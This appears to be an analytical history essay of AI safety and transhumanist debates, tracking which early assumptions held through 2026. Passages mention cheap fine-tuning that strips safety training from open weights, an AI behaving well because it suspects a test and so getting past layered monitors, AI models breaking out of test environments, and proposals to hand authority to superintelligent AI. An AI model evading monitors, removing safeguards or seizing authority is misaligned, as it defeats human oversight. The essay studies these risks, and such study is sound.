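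The groups overlapped in both founders and funders. The same few people founded the mailing lists, the institute and LessWrong, and Thiel and Tallinn funded both safety research and AGI development. In 1996 Bostrom sent the Extropians list a message that used a racial slur and called black people less intelligent than white people. He apologised for it in 2023. The message is some evidence of racist views on the list, and a reason to examine the movement's assumptions about intelligence closely. Neither the message nor the letters and founders' statements are evidence that eugenics motivated anyone to found DeepMind or OpenAI.

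James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had already attacked an earlier version of the theory in 2023. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and complained that it left out transhumanists who wanted equality and strong public institutions. In "The 'TESCREAL' Bungle" (2024), Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, objected that the label lumps together groups with quite different beliefs. The disputes about openness support this objection. Yudkowsky and Goertzel both expected superhuman AI and both worked for SIAI, but Yudkowsky wanted to keep AGI code secret, while Goertzel wanted to publish it. Nobody could have predicted which side a person would take from the label alone.

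Recent histories differ on how much ideas mattered. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker largely agrees with Gebru and Torres that technology billionaires share a faith in salvation through technology. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao writes more about money, labour and rivalry, although she also describes an almost religious belief in AGI among OpenAI's staff. In *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey reports that Thiel warned Altman in November 2023 that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company". Thiel had by then turned against Yudkowsky and was surely exaggerating.

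Ideology explains the start of the race to build AGI better than its later growth. In 2010 few investors would fund a company with that goal, and DeepMind found one at a conference for people who believed in the Singularity. Microsoft had ordinary commercial reasons to invest $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023.

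## Which assumptions lasted and which were dropped, 2019 to 2026

In July 2019, Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, about 1,800 times SIAI's 2009 budget. The early arguments had relied on guesses about how AI would arrive. By 2019, many of these guesses, including some that both sides had shared, could be checked against events.

### A small team with a clever program

In 2001 SIAI thought a small private team could write a seed AI. No small team is near the front of the field today. Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) that Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in operation, has 946 megawatts of computing equipment, which is nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

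The belief behind the small team, that insight matters more than hardware, has held up better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. He wrote that Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

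Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives an example from his data. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training, but their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

A leading AI chip of 2024 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and might manage 40 per cent of that during training. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Yudkowsky's 2006 figure for a local project was $100 million, which is roughly right for the price of one training run.

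But the final run is only part of the cost, because researchers first have to find out which ideas work, and their experiments need the same expensive chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling labour alone speeds progress up by 46 per cent, while doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

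The assumption that a small team could build AGI was therefore dropped. The companies still value insight, but they get it from thousands of experiments rather than from a few brilliant people. Hanson made much the same point about Engelbart's tools in 2008.

### Weights instead of source code

Developers used to argue about whether to publish source code, and now they argue about whether to publish model weights. In 2023, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model about a week after the company began offering them to approved researchers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a strong reasoning model, for anyone to use and change. That August, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

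The best open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, and they trail the best closed ones by some months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His estimate includes closed Chinese models, so the open ones may be slightly further behind.

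Raymond's argument for openness applies badly to model weights, because nobody can spot a mistake by reading hundreds of billions of numbers the way a programmer can by reading source code. Outsiders do still find faults in open weights by running experiments that a company would never allow on a closed model, though this is not what Hibbard or Goertzel had in mind.

The main objection to openness lasted. Once a model is published, nobody can withdraw it, and anyone can strip out its safeguards, as Bradbury had feared in 1999. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes removing the safeguards from one of Meta's models for less than $200.

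The lag between closed and open models now works like a very long staged release. If open models trail by nine months, defenders have nine months to use the stronger closed models to fix whatever a malicious user might attack. This helps against hackers but not against an AI that nobody can control, because the closed version would have escaped first. This assumption is classed as "changed" because developers now release something different, and the case for releasing it has weakened more than the case against.

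### How fast

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has come closest to measuring the process that Good described in 1965. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks inside the company, about fifteen interviews and access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

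If those central guesses are right and the effects add up, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old pace. Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much credit. If AI made the researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to buy more computers for them, and counting those computers brings AI's share below half.

METR's estimate also depends on what it compares. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. One well-known forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

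In 2008 Hanson put the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly overwhelm everyone else at below 1 per cent. Nobody wrote one by hand, and the leading companies are a few months apart, so events up to 2025 mostly matched his view. METR's findings also fit the beginning of Yudkowsky's process, but they don't show whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, which determines whether the process runs away. Mowshowitz stresses that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, among other things, so outsiders can't check this.

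METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. The question of takeoff is still open, and a lot depends on whether rivals speed up too. If two companies are three months apart and both double their pace, the gap shrinks to six weeks. If only the leader doubles its pace, it will make two years' progress in a year and end up fifteen months ahead, measured at the original pace.

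### How much warning

Under Yudkowsky's first plan, the public would have learned about the AI only after it had disabled the world's nuclear weapons. Instead, AI's arrival has been very public. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was the nearest thing yet to the "AGI Sputnik" moment Goertzel and Pitt had described, but many people have reacted with suspicion. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community.

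That disproves the idea that nobody would see AI coming. But people may still get no warning about a particular system, because the companies keep models stronger than the ones they sell. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see what goes on inside AI companies, and proposes publishing how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

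Anthropic has been less forthcoming in practice. It redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that the material could speed up other developers. Halfway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it split its computers between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is the old argument for secrecy, which is a good one if the information would help a careless rival. But the public then has to trust METR's judgement, and METR depends on Anthropic for access, which METR acknowledged as a problem.

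### Governments that act

Yudkowsky expected legislators to be ignorant, and Goertzel and Pitt thought they wouldn't know what to ban. The claim that governments would not act has proved wrong. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes two American state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report incidents.

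The European Union's AI Act goes further than New York's RAISE Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026). New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that only just falls under the RAISE Act.

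These laws make companies state their precautions and admit when something goes wrong, without requiring any official to understand a mind. Yudkowsky suggested roughly this kind of law in 2006, for a world in which the first powerful AI couldn't cause a global catastrophe, though nothing suggests that the legislators had read him.

Whether governments *can* act well enough is undecided. One weakness is that SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and by Kaplan's figures Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer. Anthropic probably still falls under the law, because its largest models may well have used more, as a commenter points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). But a rival could pass the same tests of ability with a model that the law doesn't cover. The European law presumes a serious risk above 10²⁵ operations, so it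 will cover more models for now. Hibbard's 2003 limit became outdated in the same way, but faster.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits on pretraining loss instead. Kaplan objects that companies could get round them by doing more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards, and that this could make the models less safe. Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Hibbard, arguing that a builder would satisfy the measure but miss the purpose. Kaplan didn't reject measures altogether, and Anthropic wants to combine several and have outside evaluators check them.

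Speed is still the main worry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

### The deadline

No one has built a molecular assembler, so nanotechnology is the plainest case of a dropped assumption. Yudkowsky had expected it around 2010.

In 2006 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that went from protein folding to nanotechnology, and one step in that scenario has since happened. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most proteins in a standard test about as accurately as laboratory methods, and years later biologists are still working through the consequences. This doesn't refute the scenario, because predicting the shape of a natural protein is easier than designing a machine out of proteins, but it suggests that a step that sounds decisive can still leave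 a lot of slow work to do.

The assumption that AI must be built quickly, before something worse arrives, has lasted, but the threat has changed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Yudkowsky made the same kind of argument in 1999, with nanotechnology as the threat instead of China. Both arguments share a weakness, since a careful builder gains from hurrying only if the threat is close and haste doesn't make the builder's own AI just as dangerous.

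### Proof

SIAI had hoped for an AI design that could be proved to stay friendly. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky now considers Friendly AI a failed project. His reason is that nobody can inspect today's models well enough to learn how or why they do what they do. The article covers an online debate in January 2026 between him, More, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, a designer and former president of the Extropy Institute.

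AI is now extremely good at proofs, so a shortage of mathematicians is no longer the obstacle to proving a model safe. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, mentions that Anthropic had just made a breakthrough on a "Holy Grail" problem in mathematics. But a prover needs a statement to prove, and nobody has written one that means "this model is safe", a problem Goertzel complained about in 2010.

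Proof has been dropped, and even Yudkowsky no longer expects it. Companies rely instead on tests, monitoring and outside evaluators. Others defended this as the "Swiss cheese" model, in which several imperfect safeguards cover each other's holes. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous act in ten. If they fail independently, only one act in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same acts, one in ten still gets through. An AI that behaves well because it suspects a test could get past several safeguards for the same reason, so the layers may protect people least against the kind of AI that Yudkowsky worries about.

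### Promises to hold back

In 2001 Yudkowsky mocked the "we" in Joy's essay, because no group existed that could decide to give anything up. Some companies are now trying to act as such a group. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that precautions could keep up. OpenAI's Altman and SpaceX's Musk responded favourably, but *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that other executives bristled at the idea that their companies couldn't ensure safety by themselves.

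In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff moved to safety projects. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones.

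The six-week training delay is a real but limited sacrifice for a company in a close race. In the 2013 race model, a leader that knows its rivals' strength takes exactly as many precautions as its lead allows. Giving up six weeks of a lead of a few months is consistent with that model, so the delay shows that a company will give up part of its lead, but not that it would give up first place. Smaller-scale research also continues. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

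A company that promises to stop at a threshold has to notice when it has reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race. That is a good reason for suspicion, although the leading company also has the most time to spare. Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits, so he isn't asking people to rely on promises alone. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei would block the training of models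 that pass certain thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

The embedded evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. Hibbard had proposed something very similar in 2003, with inspectors on the design teams of private projects, but no document connects the two proposals. I'd call restraint undecided, except that six weeks is more than anyone on the lists would have predicted from a company that had just sold $81 billion of shares.

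### An AI that governs

Yudkowsky explicitly dropped the Sysop in 2001, but the question of whether humanity should hand authority to a superintelligence returned in November 2026. Mills reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority over to superintelligent systems. An old company slide that came out in litigation described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people shouldn't accept a handover of society to AI, and Altman also spoke in favor of human agency.

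Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Mills quotes him as saying that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Axios stood by its original report.

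Sandberg or More could have written Amodei's sentence about legitimacy, which rejects the Sysop even if it would govern well. Yudkowsky, by contrast, used to answer his critics by asking what good thing the Sysop would forbid.

Amodei separates governing a society from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The distinction is sound for driving a car, but it is harder to apply to his 2024 essay, in which he imagined an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people, perhaps by a rule derived from human values. Distributing a society's income is a task, but it is also most of what governments argue about. The idea resembles coherent extrapolated volition, but there is no other connection between them.

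The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science. Officials could then still make the final decisions without understanding what they were approving.

The builders no longer publicly aim to build a governing AI, but many people still expect one. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Axios that this expectation is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, and that some of them don't think such an AI would be good. Yudkowsky made the same distinction in 2001 when he called the Sysop a prediction and not a decision.

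### Yudkowsky changes sides

Yudkowsky once made it a principle not to suppress technology. In a March 2023 article in *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) made the full case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want a treaty that puts powerful chips under international monitoring, and suggest nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without such monitoring. They also want to stop people from publishing research that makes AI more efficient.

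Eight of those chips can do roughly 10¹⁶ operations per second, about ten times the limit in Hibbard's draft law, which Yudkowsky attacked in 2003.

In 2006 he had called the situation hopeless if only a unanimous strategy could work, and his book's title describes almost exactly that situation. He turns to airstrikes because a few powerful countries that are prepared to use force don't need everyone's consent. In the January debate he said he would count such a treaty as a success if humanity survived, even if enforcing it started a conventional war.

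The threat of force has a precedent in his 1999 position, which already made an exception for stopping proliferation, by conquest if necessary. He has now extended that exception to stopping the first builder as well, which puts him close to den Otter, his opponent in 1999.

His old objection, that computers improve until a lone hacker can do the job, still applies. Eight chips running for a year at 40 per cent of their capacity would do about 10²³ operations, a thousandth of a 10²⁶ run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about sixfold each year. At that rate, the hacker could match today's run in just under four years. This is presumably why Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the research as well as restrict the chips, although research is far harder to police.

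The estimate may be too gloomy, because many improvements help only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with an invented example of a technique that saves a tenth on a small run and three-quarters on a large one. A hacker with eight chips would get much less than the full sixfold gain. But backslashN is right that Kaplan's figures are bad news for any treaty that depends on finding big computers.

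### The other Extropians

Goertzel's position has hardly changed. In 2017 he founded SingularityNET, a network with no central owner on which anybody can offer AI services, and his team is rewriting OpenCog as an open-source system called Hyperon. He answered Yudkowsky and Soares in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), and still thinks a decentralised AGI that many people help to shape is the safest kind. Giant data centres are a bigger problem for him than Yudkowsky's arguments, because volunteers can share code much more easily than they can assemble a gigawatt of computing capacity.

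More has also kept his main argument. He said at the January debate that everyone alive is dying and that AGI could help, as he had in reply to Joy in 2000. Other participants wanted a "technological immune system" of defences rather than total control, or thought people should enhance their own brains. Vita-More said that the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades and still weren't aligned.

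It's a good line, but the four can disagree safely because none of them can overpower the others, and a superintelligence would change that. Mindplex's reporter, who belongs to what he calls the hardline pro-AI camp, liked the line better. His magazine grew out of SingularityNET, so Yudkowsky did not get a neutral write-up.

### The six assumptions of 2003

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's case for regulation rested on six mistaken assumptions. Twenty-three years later the score is closer than either man would have liked.

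| Assumption, in short | How it looks in December 2026 | Who was nearer |
|---|---|---|
| AI is only a powerful tool | AI models have broken out of test environments and attacked real platforms | Yudkowsky |
| Power follows computing, and everyone has much the same theory | The owners of the biggest computers lead, a few months apart, though better algorithms bring much of the gain | Hibbard |
| AI arrives gradually, with no "first" AI | True so far, but AI has begun to speed up its own development | Undecided |
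| Giving an AI good values is easy | The leading companies delay or withhold models because they can't do it reliably | Yudkowsky |
| Officials can read an AI's values off its design | Nobody can, including the people who trained it | Yudkowsky |
| Society and the builders want different settings, and society should get its way | Speed and security are such settings, and one leading builder is asking for laws on both | Hibbard |

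The record from 2019 to 2026 favors Yudkowsky on three of the five assumptions and Hibbard on two. But Hibbard had denied at the time that he thought safe AI was easy, or that an AI would serve only its users' short-term goals. So only the result on the fifth assumption clearly counts against a position he had defended.

That row also weakens Yudkowsky's argument against regulation, which was that the builders would understand their designs and the officials would not. Both men assumed that people would write the program. Companies now train their models instead, and neither builders nor officials can read the result. The builders still know more than the inspectors, but they lack the understanding that was supposed to make inspectors unnecessary.
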